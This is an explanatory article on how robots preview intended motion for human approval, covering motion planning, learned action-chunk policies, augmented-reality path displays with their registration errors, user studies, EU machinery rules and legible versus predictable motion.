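# Previewing a robot's intended motion for human approval: simulation, augmented reality and legible movement

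## What an approver sees and what a learned robot policy does

A preview is a depiction of motion that a robot has not yet made, such as an animated robot on a screen, a path drawn over the real workspace in a headset, or a short generated video. The approver is the person who looks at the preview and accepts, rejects or edits the motion. Previews were developed alongside robots that plan a whole movement in advance. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into actions, choosing new actions every fraction of a second. For these robots, it is much less clear that the motion the approver accepts is the motion the robot will make.

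People want previews partly because a robot's failed attempt changes the scene, often irreversibly. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason its robot software reviews a motion before making it. People also struggle to guess a robot's intentions from its body. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) holds that a robot is trustworthy only if people can anticipate its actions and infer its goals. It gives the example of an assistive arm that carries a cup towards someone without revealing whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. The arm may do its job correctly and still leave the person unable to coordinate with it. Pagliarani and colleagues want the movement itself to convey most of this information, and they warn against using other cues to make up for motion that people cannot follow.

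The example here is again a cup, which a robot arm on a kitchen counter has to pick up and put on a shelf that already holds a wine glass.

### Planning first, then moving

Conventionally, a motion planner works out the entire movement before the arm moves. Many roboticists use MoveIt, a planning framework that runs on the Robot Operating System, an open-source collection of robot software. MoveIt keeps a geometric model of the arm and the obstacles around it. The operator specifies a start and a goal, and the planner uses the model to search for a collision-free path between them.

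*LARC* (2026), a study of how to certify robot motions, follows a typical sequence for a simulated six-jointed arm. MoveIt first checks that the arm doesn't collide with itself or the scene at the start or the goal. A planner called RRTConnect then finds a path by growing two random trees of arm positions, one from each end, until they meet. The next step assigns a time to each position, which turns the path into a trajectory. The software fills in the motion between the planned points and rechecks it at 50 instants per second before accepting it.

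*ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset interface to MoveIt in which the operator watches a virtual robot run through the planned path and judges, for instance, how close it comes to nearby objects. The "Execute Trajectory" button sends the planned trajectory to the real robot's controller, which drives the joints along it. RViz shows the same preview on an ordinary computer screen.

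In the cup example, the approver watches the virtual arm lift the cup, curve around the wine glass and reach the shelf. Because RRTConnect grows its search trees randomly, a second request might return a different path, but each path is fixed before the approver sees it. The controller only has to follow the path she accepts. If somebody moves the glass into that path after planning, the arm will hit it unless other software is monitoring the scene.

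### How a learned policy chooses its motion

A learned policy has no finished trajectory to show. Engineers train it on demonstrations, usually recordings of people steering the robot through the task. If they start from a pretrained vision-language model, which already relates images to text, the result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, set out the cycle that such policies commonly run through:

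1. The robot collects its most recent observations: a view of the scene, plus the position of its own gripper.
2. The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions. In their system each action has seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper.
3. The robot executes only the first N actions of the chunk.
4. It observes the scene again and returns to the policy for a new chunk.

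Roboticists call this receding-horizon execution. A rollout is one run of it from the first observation to the end of the task. The policy draws a chunk A = (a₁, …, a_H) from a probability distribution π(A | O), where O stands for the observations, and the robot carries out a₁ to a_N, with N ≤ H.

*ActionCache* (2026) sorts VLAs into those that produce actions one token at a time, as a language model produces words, and those that generate a whole chunk by diffusion or flow matching. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a usable chunk remains. In training, its network learns to predict the noise that engineers added to demonstrated chunks. Flow matching also turns noise into a chunk, but more directly. *ScaleVLA* (2026) mixes a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε according to A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, so that τ = 0 gives pure noise and τ = 1 gives the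 demonstration. It trains the network to predict the velocity A − ε, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in four steps.

Fresh noise can lead to a different chunk from the same camera image. The two chunks may differ by a few millimetres, or they may do the task in different ways, which roboticists call modes. The policy in *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method, learned to approach a contact point from the left or the right with equal likelihood. A policy trained on examples of people grasping cups both by the rim and around the side may use either grasp, so an approver who has watched one sampled chunk has seen only one of the motions the policy could produce.

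Chunks are also short. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) run their policies at 20 actions per second, with chunks of 30 actions and a new query after every 10. Each chunk therefore covers 1.5 seconds, of which the robot executes the first half second. If the cup takes 20 seconds to reach the shelf, a robot with these settings queries its policy 40 times and discards two thirds of the proposed actions. Other teams choose different numbers to improve performance. In *Diffusion Policy*, executing eight actions per chunk worked best for most of the tasks, because executing more made the robot slow to react. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA called π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects and found that chunks of about one second worked best on both. *Rho* (2026), which describes another VLA, lets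 whoever deploys the model choose whether to run the full prediction or query again sooner. How much of a displayed path the robot will follow can therefore depend on a controller setting, which the approver would have to ask about.

So the policy's output at the start doesn't show the cup arriving on the shelf. The chunk for the tenth second depends on a camera image that won't exist until then. Previewing the whole job requires substitute images, which can come from a digital twin (a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings that engineers keep matched to the real ones) or a world model (a learned model that predicts future observations, often as video).

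One of Li and colleagues' findings is a problem for previewing chunks as a way around this. They trained one version of their policy that barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. When the robot queried it too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so the policy predicted the same slow start again and the arm never got going. Frequent querying helped only when the new prediction differed from the old one, so some of what makes these robots responsive also makes a preview of the old prediction out of date.

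### Preview divergence and reading error

Suppose the approver accepts the cup's path and the arm then surprises her. The preview may have shown a grasp from the side, while the arm came down from above. This difference between the motion shown and the motion executed is called preview divergence. Alternatively, the arm may have done exactly what the preview showed, but she thought the cup would pass well in front of the wine glass when it actually passed two centimetres from the stem. Misjudging what the preview showed is called a reading error.

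From where she stands the two feel the same, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let b be the motion she believes she accepted, s the motion shown and e the motion executed, and let d measure the distance between two trajectories, for example the widest gap between the gripper's positions at any one moment. Then

d(b, e) ≤ d(b, s) + d(s, e).

The left-hand side is the size of the approver's surprise. The first term on the right is reading error and the second is preview divergence, and reducing one does not reduce the other. Even with a headset that conveys depth perfectly, the policy may sample a different grasp from the one she previewed. If she misreads the preview, the motion can still surprise her when the controller replays the approved trajectory exactly.

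With a conventional planner, the divergence term is small as long as the controller tracks well, so most of the risk of surprise comes from the approver misreading the preview. Ngui and colleagues note that an operator viewing the scene on a flat screen may have to inspect it from many angles to perceive the robot's movement accurately. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about paths drawn over a camera image, where depth and orientation can be hard to judge. Both teams present this as a reason for building headset displays, not as a measured result. With a learned policy, the approver can still misread the preview, and the divergence term may also be large.

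Divergence from the preview is sometimes welcome. If a child nudges the cup after the approver has said yes, a policy that takes new observations can follow the cup to its new place, while a controller replaying the old trajectory closes the gripper where the cup used to be. Most approvers would prefer the robot that departed from its preview. But they would not want a robot to switch to a rim grasp when the cup holds hot tea, and d cannot distinguish these cases. A useful account of divergence must specify which differences matter to the approver.

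### Approval before motion and live supervision

A preview can help an operator make a single decision before the robot moves, or monitor the robot for the whole run. In ERUPT, the operator approves the motion beforehand, and the robot stays still until they press the button.

Auriga keeps that order but puts an AI model in the approver's place. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, proposes a movement in several stages for a two-armed robot. While the simulation is paused, the surrounding software compiles the proposal into a preview showing the route, the number of time steps it takes and warnings about tight clearances. If the model goes ahead, the software runs the previewed trajectory and stops the robot when a stage ends outside its tolerance. StellarEdge AI justifies the design with a diagnostic test on 210 simulated episodes. The same model succeeded in 76.2% of them when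 it could move objects directly, without an arm, but in only 22.5% when it drove the arm through an ordinary interface, which issues motions from the latest images and never shows the full route. The arm missed grasps by millimetres or struck the rims of containers, and such collisions were discovered only after it had moved. Auriga reached 59.2% on the same episodes, but it also added better 3D measurement, finer control and recovery from failed grasps, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the preview. A model's success at reading previews is also poor evidence of how well a person would read them.

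In live supervision, the arm keeps moving unless the operator intervenes. Jiang and colleagues give the operator a headset that shows the policy's predicted motion in the real workspace as two coloured trails, one for each tip of the gripper. The operator squeezes a trigger to take control and releases it once the predictions, which stay on display, look sensible again. In a cooking task, operators stepped in when the trails headed for the pot before the gripper had picked up the carrot. After further training on the operators' corrections, a diffusion policy succeeded 70.3% of the time on average and a VLA 76.9%, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% with HG-DAgger, an older method of learning from human takeovers. This comparison does not show how well operators foresaw errors, because it measures the success of the retrained policies and combines the effect of the preview with that of a new training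 objective that uses the rejected predictions.

The arrangements also differ in what counts as consent. A planned motion doesn't start if the approver looks away, but a supervisor who looks away has in effect agreed to whatever the policy does. With the settings above, the supervisor has about 1.5 seconds to notice an error that first appears at the far end of the trails, judge it and squeeze the trigger. The policy will replace that stretch of path twice before the arm reaches it, so a supervisor who intervenes never learns whether the policy would have corrected the error.

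At three seconds per decision, approving each of the cup task's 40 chunks would add two minutes to a 20-second job. Pauses also lower the success rate when the scene is moving. In Li and colleagues' conveyor-belt trials, policies that executed ten actions and then stopped the arm to compute the next chunk succeeded 20% of the time, against 60 to 75% for methods that computed it while the arm was moving. Those pauses lasted only as long as the computation, and a person would take longer.

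### The European rule on planned actions

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require some robots to communicate their "planned actions" to operators. The requirement, in point (g) of section 1.1.6 of Annex III, covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine so that it tells operators, in a way they can understand, things such as what it will do next and why. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instructs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the same annex, to apply by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly note on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the Machinery Regulation's starting date.

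The duty is much weaker than a right of approval. It is one of several ergonomic principles meant to spare operators discomfort, fatigue and stress. Point (g) does not specify how the plan must be displayed or how accurate it must be, and it does not require the machine to wait for an answer. Neither Article 3 nor the definitions at the start of Annex III explain "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a policy whose parameters stay fixed after sale. "Operator" covers people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so a guest in the kitchen would not normally count. The regulation might not apply to the kitchen robot at all, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage rules, apart from electrically operated furniture.

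Two neighbouring provisions affect the choice between approval and supervision. The same list of principles includes avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is hard to reconcile with making an operator watch predicted paths for a whole shift. Section 1.2.1 of the annex, in the European Union's official text, requires that the control systems of self-evolving machines never cause actions outside the machine's "defined task and movement space", and that people can correct the machine at all times. These duties apply regardless of what a preview showed or who approved it.

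## Drawing the planned path over the real workspace

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of her surroundings. An approver using it can stand at the kitchen counter and watch a virtual arm carry a virtual cup past the real wine glass. On an ordinary screen, she would have to compare the path with a model of the glass, which may be misplaced or missing. Most of the systems below, which some of their designers call mixed reality, draw a route or goal that the robot's software has already chosen.

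### From joint angles to graphics

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, describe a complete system for the Microsoft HoloLens, a headset with see-through lenses. MoveIt supplies the path as a list of joint angles, each set with a time attached. To draw the arm, the software has to turn these angles into positions, a calculation that roboticists call forward kinematics. For an arm whose joints are at angles q₁ to qₙ, the position and orientation of the gripper are

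T(q) = T₁(q₁) T₂(q₂) … Tₙ(qₙ),

where each matrix on the right gives the rotation and displacement of one link of the arm relative to the link before it. Take a flat arm with two links, 40 cm and 30 cm long. If the first link rises 30° above the horizontal and the second bends up by another 45°, the gripper is 40 cos 30° + 30 cos 75° ≈ 42 cm out from the shoulder and 40 sin 30° + 30 sin 75° ≈ 49 cm above it. Stopping the multiplication early gives the position of the elbow, which the software needs in order to draw the whole arm.

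These positions are relative to the robot's base. The headset uses a different coordinate system, which it builds by mapping the room with cameras, a depth sensor and motion sensors. Registration connects the two systems. A point p on the robot appears in the headset's coordinates at

p′ = Rp + t,

where R is a rotation and t a displacement. Once the software has R and t, it can redraw the arm from the wearer's viewpoint as she walks about.

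There are several ways to find R and t. In Rosen and colleagues' system, the wearer uses a hand gesture to drag a life-size virtual robot onto the real one. The team considered QR tags, which would have let the software recalibrate constantly, but chose the manual method because the headset had trouble tracking around complicated or shiny robots. In Ngui and colleagues' ERUPT, the user places a marker on a tabletop that the headset has scanned, and the software puts the virtual robot's base there. In *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), Gu, Cosgun and colleagues fixed a marker to the floor and measured its position on their mobile robot's map by hand. Because that robot drives around, its drawn position also depends on how well it can locate itself.

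A phone can overlay the same graphics on its live camera image, or a projector can display them in the workspace itself. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) provides free software that lets a mobile robot project its route into its surroundings. In a field experiment described in *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot to Communicate*, people understood a robot's upcoming movement from projected arrows and a simplified map. Bystanders can see a projection without wearing a headset, but Rosen and colleagues point out that projectors need controlled lighting, that objects can block the beam, and that only a few people at once can see 3D graphics in the right perspective.

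### How registration error moves the path

Suppose the rotation R is wrong by a small angle θ, and the graphics line up with the real robot only at its base. A point at distance r from the base, measured at right angles to the axis of the error, then shifts by 2r sin(θ/2), which is almost exactly rθ for small θ in radians. An error of one degree (0.01745 radians) therefore shifts the drawn path by about 17 mm at one metre and 52 mm at three metres. An error in the translation t can add up to its full length to these figures.

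If the cup's real path passes 20 mm from the stem of the wine glass, a one-degree error can make the gap look like 3 mm, and the approver may reject a good path. The opposite error is worse, because a path that will just touch the glass can appear to miss it by 17 mm.

A one-degree error in a marker's orientation is easy to make, because on a marker 10 cm wide it corresponds to misplacing one edge by 1.7 mm relative to the opposite edge. The same misplacement causes a smaller angular error on a larger marker, and placing the marker beside the work keeps r, the distance between them, short.

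Registration also gets worse with use. Rosen and colleagues noticed the graphics drifting by several centimetres over a long session. Gu and colleagues' headset lost track of its position many times, and the wearer had to walk back to the marker, look at it and say "Calibrate". Delay adds to the misalignment when the robot is moving. Gu and colleagues' software updated the robot's drawn position ten times a second, and at its top speed of one metre per second the robot covers 10 cm between updates. The 60 updates a second that they recommend would reduce this to less than 2 cm. None of their participants complained that the misalignment affected how they saw the system, but the task was to avoid a robot in a corridor, where a few centimetres hardly matter.

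Registration error is a form of preview divergence because the path the approver sees at the counter differs from the path the arm takes there, even when the controller replays the plan perfectly. A preview on a screen avoids this error, but any camera used to locate obstacles for it still needs its own calibration.

### Choosing what to draw

*Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* (Walker, Phung and colleagues, 2022) reports that designers have experimented with such displays for about 30 years without agreeing on shared terms, and it proposes a classification. The main designs for showing future motion differ in how much of that motion the viewer has to work out.

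| Display | What the viewer sees | What she has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Animated ghost robot | A virtual robot moving through the whole plan | How close it came to each object, from memory or by watching again |
| Ghost trail | Several copies of the robot along its path | The motion between the copies, and the timing |
| Gripper line | The curve that the gripper will follow | Where the elbow and forearm will go |
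| Waypoints | The robot's stops, joined by lines | How much room its body needs |
| Goal marker | The destination | The route |
| Safety zone | The area that the robot may use or that people should avoid | Where in the area the robot will be, and when |

Rosen and colleagues started with the animation, which was the easiest for the headset to draw. In early tests, people had to watch it several times to inspect the entire path. A continuous trail of arms looked cluttered and took too much computing power. A line tracing the gripper's path would have needed little computing power, but it can hide a collision further up the arm, such as an elbow hitting an open cupboard door while the cup passes safely. They chose a sparse ghost trail, shaded from light to dark to show direction. They also simplified the virtual arms, because overloading the HoloLens slows both its graphics and its position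 tracking, which makes the image drift out of place.

A safety zone is less specific than a path and easier for a robot to stay within. Chang, Luebbers and colleagues tested safety zones with 20 people working near a drone. The headset drew a coloured grid on the floor to show which areas were for the robot and which were for the person, who could point to an area to request a change. A robot can vary its route within its own area without making the display wrong, which would suit a learned policy. A headset can draw such a policy's current action chunk, or a path the policy has sketched, but not a settled plan for the whole job.

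### Spotting collisions in an arm's path

Rosen and colleagues asked 32 novices to decide whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 movements of a Baxter robot in three ways. With a HoloLens headset, they saw a ghost trail over the real table and could walk around it. With a monitor, they saw the same trail beside a 3D scan of the scene and changed the view with a mouse and keyboard. With no display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. Half the movements led to a collision, but the participants didn't know the proportion. The blocks hid one another from any single viewpoint.

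| | HoloLens | Monitor | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mean time per judgement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

Sensitivity corrects for people who press "collision" whenever they are in doubt. It is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms, after converting both to a standardised scale. The headset did significantly better than the monitor and no display on accuracy and sensitivity, while the monitor did not do significantly better than no display. The times with no display aren't comparable because they depended on how fast the arm moved.

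The team's headline 15% gain in accuracy is relative and amounts to ten percentage points. The headset also cut the time per judgement by 38% compared with the monitor. The 2017 conference paper by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, gives the reduction as 62%, but its mean times are the same, and 62% is the share of the monitor time that headset users needed.

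Every participant did the trials without a display first, so practice may have improved their results with the monitor and the headset. Practice can't easily explain the headset's lead over the monitor, because half the participants used the headset first and half used the monitor first. However, wrong answers had no consequences for participants, and an approver who would have to clean up after a mistake might look for longer.

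The researchers had recorded all 14 movements in advance, so the path could not change after a participant had judged it. People using the headset still misjudged about three movements in 14. Some of these errors presumably came from misreading the trail. Some may have come from registration error, since participants noticed that the trail did not always line up with the robot. The experiment did not separate the two causes.

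### Sharing a space with a moving robot

In the best-known study of mobile robots, *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018), participants did their own work beside a drone and had no control over its route. University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018) compares the setting to a small warehouse. Participants moved between six stations, threading beads in a given colour order, and tried to finish as many strings as they could in eight minutes. If the drone came to their station, they had to stop and move away. They had to keep at least two metres from it, according to a slide presentation on the study, also titled *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Wei, 2019). Anyone who could tell where the drone was going next could choose another station and lose less time.

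The team compared four displays with a headset that showed no graphics, with 12 people in each of the five conditions. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, which reprints an interview with the study's co-author Daniel Szafir, describes three of the displays in detail. NavPoints joined the drone's future stops with lines and put two timers above each stop, for the drone's arrival and departure. Arrow sent an arrowhead ahead of the drone along its exact path, and the arrowhead left a line behind it. Gaze turned the drone into a large flying eye that looked towards its next destination. The fourth display, Utilities, showed the drone's current position on a small map and pointed towards the drone when it was out of view.

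Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, reports that NavPoints, Arrow and Gaze all significantly reduced the time people lost to interruptions. Utilities did not (p = 0.104), probably because it showed where the drone was but not where it would go. Participants rated NavPoints 6.96 out of 7 for usefulness, Arrow 6.67, Gaze 5.83 and Utilities 4.21. Only NavPoints made the drone's intentions significantly clearer than the headset without graphics did. One participant found the eye in Gaze easy to follow but said it made them "very nervous".

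These gains depended on planning the drone's route in advance. The departure time had to be set before a timer could count down to it, and Arrow traced a path that the drone had not yet flown.

Gu and colleagues had eighteen participants fetch objects from around the corners of a T-junction, in a set-up meant to resemble warehouse picking, while a wheeled robot drove back and forth out of sight. Headphones playing industrial noise kept participants from hearing the robot. The headset showed nothing in the first round. In the second, it showed a model of the robot through the wall and a grid on the floor, and in the third it added an arrow from the robot to its goal.

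The perceived risk of collision fell from 4.1 to 2.8 and then to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. The time to fetch an object hardly changed, at 24.6, 25.6 and 25.1 seconds. The average time people spent within a metre of the robot rose from 4.4 to 6.0 seconds, though it varied widely from person to person. Gu and colleagues suggest that people felt more comfortable near the robot when they knew what it was doing, but the graphics could also have made them less careful. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the robot. These measurements don't establish Gu and colleagues' conclusion that physical safety improved as well as perceived safety.

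The robot's software picked each goal at random and drove the robot there in a straight line, so the arrow showed a destination and route that the software had already chosen. If the laser scanner detected someone in the way, the robot slowed down and then reversed. The arrow was designed to keep pointing from the robot to the goal, so the robot would move in the opposite direction to the arrow while it reversed.

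A more recent study uses an ordinary Android phone instead of a headset. Researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University showed 58 people a mobile robot's destination as a virtual pushpin, its planned route, or a virtual copy of the robot surrounded by a buffer zone. Participants scored an average of 86.5% on questions about the robot's goal, the obstacles in its way and the areas that would stay safe for people, according to NYU Tandon's announcement, *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*. More than 96% of participants said the display improved their understanding of the robot's intentions.

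NYU Tandon presents this as a substantial improvement in awareness but gives no score for people without the display, so we can't tell how large any improvement was. The score also can't be compared with Rosen and colleagues' 76%, because recognising a destination or an obstacle is a different task from judging whether an elbow will hit a block. The announcement refers to planned routes but does not specify whether the robot could change them during a trial.

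### Showing where the robot will grasp

A preview can also reveal that the robot has misjudged an object's position. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021), 16 people handed a cube to a robot arm. The headset drew a wireframe cube where the robot's software estimated the real one to be, with a see-through gripper closed around it to show the planned grasp.

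With accurate sensing, four handovers failed with the display and four without it. The researchers then shifted the cube's estimated position by about 10 cm and its estimated orientation by about 10° around each axis. Ten handovers failed without the display but only four with it, because people could see where the gripper was heading and move the cube to meet it. These are small numbers, from 48 successful handovers in each condition, but they suggest that the display helped most when the robot's estimate was wrong.

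The software kept updating the drawn grasp as the cube moved, until the person gave a voice command. It then fixed the grasp, and the arm moved to it in a straight line. The person therefore committed to one particular grasp, whereas a learned policy might still sample a different one after the command.

If a wireframe cup appears 3 cm to the left of the real cup, the robot's estimate of the cup's position may be wrong, or the headset may have slipped, causing a registration error. The approver should refuse the motion if the estimate is wrong, but the path may be good if the headset has slipped. Showing a virtual copy of the arm in its current position would help her tell which has happened, because a slipped headset would displace that copy too.

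### Changing the scene before approval

In Rosen and colleagues' system, an approver who dislikes a path can move the goal or ask for a new plan, which is very unlikely to follow the same path. Their experiment did not test either option.

ERUPT lets the user change what the planner has to avoid. In one demonstration, Ngui and colleagues place a virtual arm on the same table as a real one of the same type. The user sets the start to match the real arm, drags the virtual gripper to a goal, and creates a virtual obstacle, which she resizes and positions. MoveIt adds this obstacle to its geometric model and plans around it. The user then walks around the moving preview to check its clearances from different sides. If she is satisfied, she has the real arm carry out the same trajectory.

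The virtual obstacle might represent a machine to be installed later, or a place where a person is likely to be. In the kitchen, the approver could put a box around the wine glass. The box needs extra room because its position depends on the same registration as the graphics. To guarantee a gap of 20 mm when registration may be off by 17 mm, she should leave 37 mm on each side.

Simple boxes are also quick to add to the planner's model. A cube took 38 ms on average. A detailed shape with 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds, and the headset's frame rate dropped as low as one frame per second. The headset can import boxes around furniture from its scan of the room, but someone may still have to add smaller things such as the glass.

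ERUPT handles only stationary obstacles, and users can't yet correct a trajectory by hand. Ngui and colleagues measured the system's speed but ran no user study, so there is no evidence that walking around its previews helps people catch bad plans. The virtual box also works only because the planner uses a geometric model. A policy that acts on camera images will not avoid the box unless engineers build in a way to account for it.

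### Occlusion, depth, clutter and headset limits

Rosen and colleagues note in their conference paper that the HoloLens did not reproduce occlusion, the way a nearer object hides what is behind it. A virtual arm behind a real block therefore appeared in full, as though it were in front. Software can hide the covered parts by comparing the graphics with a depth map of the room, but depth sensors often miss glass, which makes a path behind a wine glass hard to judge. Walking around the scene is a simpler remedy. About a third of Rosen and colleagues' participants mentioned liking this freedom, although some found it physically difficult to move around the robot. Gu and colleagues wanted people to see the robot through a wall, so the lack of occlusion was useful to them.

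Distance is harder to judge when people can see through objects, so Gu and colleagues drew their grid on the floor. NavPoints put a shadow on the ground beneath each of the drone's stops. Szafir's team also tried drawing the route itself on the floor, but dropped this after early tests because it didn't show the drone's height. Headsets give each eye its own view, which helps with depth, but a 2009 review by Santos and colleagues, cited by Rosen and colleagues, found broadly conflicting results in earlier comparisons between head-mounted displays and flat screens. The HoloLens's advantage in spotting collisions may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

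Adding more graphics to solve these problems can create clutter. Szafir's team also tried virtual walls around the drone's future path. The walls kept appearing and disappearing as it flew, and people found them confusing. Newbury and colleagues made their virtual gripper faint so it wouldn't block the view of the real cube. In Gu and colleagues' study, 12 of the 18 participants named the robot model the most helpful part of the display, and some thought the arrow was unnecessary. One said more features "would just start to introduce clutter".

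Early headsets also showed graphics in only a small part of the wearer's view. To make up for this, people in Gu and colleagues' study looked around for the robot, and some asked for a warning sound when it was close. The map and pointers in Utilities addressed the same problem, but didn't significantly reduce interruptions. Wei adds that participants in the drone study found the HoloLens uncomfortable. A phone puts no weight on the head, but it takes up a hand and shows the scene from the camera's position instead of the viewer's eyes. An approver holding one over the counter could see a gap between the cup and the glass that would disappear if she moved the phone to one side.

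## Legible and predictable motion

A robot can also reveal its goal by the way it moves, which requires no headset or registration. An arm reaching for a cup beside a jar might swing wide of the jar early on, so that anyone watching can rule the jar out. This isn't a preview, because observers can infer the goal only once the arm is moving. It can help a live supervisor or a bystander, but not someone deciding whether the arm should start.

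Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Similarly, people make some effort to write clearly for a stranger, but we expect a diary to be in the writer's usual handwriting.

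### How an observer infers the goal

The model is based on the principle of rational action, an idea from psychology that people interpret a movement as an efficient way of reaching some goal. A cost function C assigns lower values to trajectories ξ that the observer would consider more efficient. The predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]), so the trajectory with the lowest C is the most predictable.

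An observer who doesn't know the goal weighs each candidate by how efficient the path so far would be for reaching it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the probability of a goal G, once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, as

P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G).

Here V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from Q to G, P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G via the path so far with the cost of the best path from the start. A goal keeps a high probability if the path so far has added little to the lowest possible cost of reaching it.

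The formula comes from Bayes' rule and the assumption that a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. Strictly, the observer would have to consider every way the robot could finish the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa replace these with the lowest-cost one, an approximation that works well when the cost function is roughly quadratic.

The cost of the path so far, C[ξ_S→Q], is the same for every goal, so it cancels out and the result depends only on the robot's current position. A pause or change of speed along the way has no effect, although a person might infer a lot from either.

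The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t,

where T is the duration. The weight f(t) is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end, because by then any motion has given its goal away.

### A cup and a jar 20 cm apart

Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0), with positions in metres. The cup stands at (0.1, 0.5) and the jar at (−0.1, 0.5), and the observer considers them equally likely targets. Let the cost be 20 times the length of the path in metres. Both objects are the same distance from the start, so V_G(S) cancels out too, which leaves

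P(cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(d_jar − d_cup))),

where d_jar and d_cup are the gripper's distances from the two objects. The table compares a straight path with one that bends to the right, away from the jar. The bent path consists of two straight pieces, and the gripper moves at a constant speed on both paths.

| | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper's position midway | (0.05, 0.25) | (0.12, 0.25) |
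| Distance to the cup | 0.255 m | 0.251 m |
| Distance to the jar | 0.292 m | 0.333 m |
| Probability of the cup | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Length of the whole path | 0.510 m | 0.528 m |
| Legibility score | 0.62 | 0.69 |

With an extra 18 mm of travel, or about 4%, the observer is much surer of the goal at the midway point. The factor of 20 is an assumption about how strongly she expects the robot to be efficient. With a factor of 10, the two probabilities would be only 0.59 and 0.69.

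Dragan and Srinivasa use a different cost function, based on the square of the robot's speed, which also makes the straight path the most predictable. Their software starts with that path and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the legibility score. The bend away from the other object results from these adjustments, not from a programmed rule to exaggerate, and it grows when the objects are closer together.

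### Which property an approver needs

The same 18 mm of exaggeration reduces the path's predictability score to 0.69 times that of the straight path, so someone who knows that the arm is reaching for the cup has more reason to wonder what it is doing. Legibility and predictability do not conflict on an otherwise empty counter, where the straight path has only one plausible goal, or for the middle object of three in a row, where bending either way would suggest a neighbouring object.

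Without a limit, the calculation produces absurd motion. If the gripper in the example swung a full metre to the right, the probability of the cup at the midway point would rise to 0.98, but the path would be nearly four times as long as the straight one. An observer would more likely conclude that the arm was reaching for something else or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the search to a "trust region" of trajectories with C[ξ] ≤ β, where β sets how far the robot may depart from what people expect.

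An approver who asked for the cup and watched a preview end there already knows the goal. She needs predictable motion, because a wide swing gives her no new information and makes it harder to tell whether the arm is doing what she accepted. If the arm moves as she would expect even without the preview, a detail she misread in it is less likely to surprise her. Exaggerated motion can also bring the arm closer to obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulated scenes, the legible path ran closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because passing on that side ruled out the other goal.

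However, the supervisor knows only the goal she approved. If the policy has mistaken the jar for the cup, the mistake takes longer to notice in a straight reach than in an exaggerated one. Legible motion could help a supervisor who is watching live for this kind of error, even though she knows what the robot is supposed to pick up.

### What people inferred from the motion

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which rewarded early correct answers, averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Other participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the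 predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

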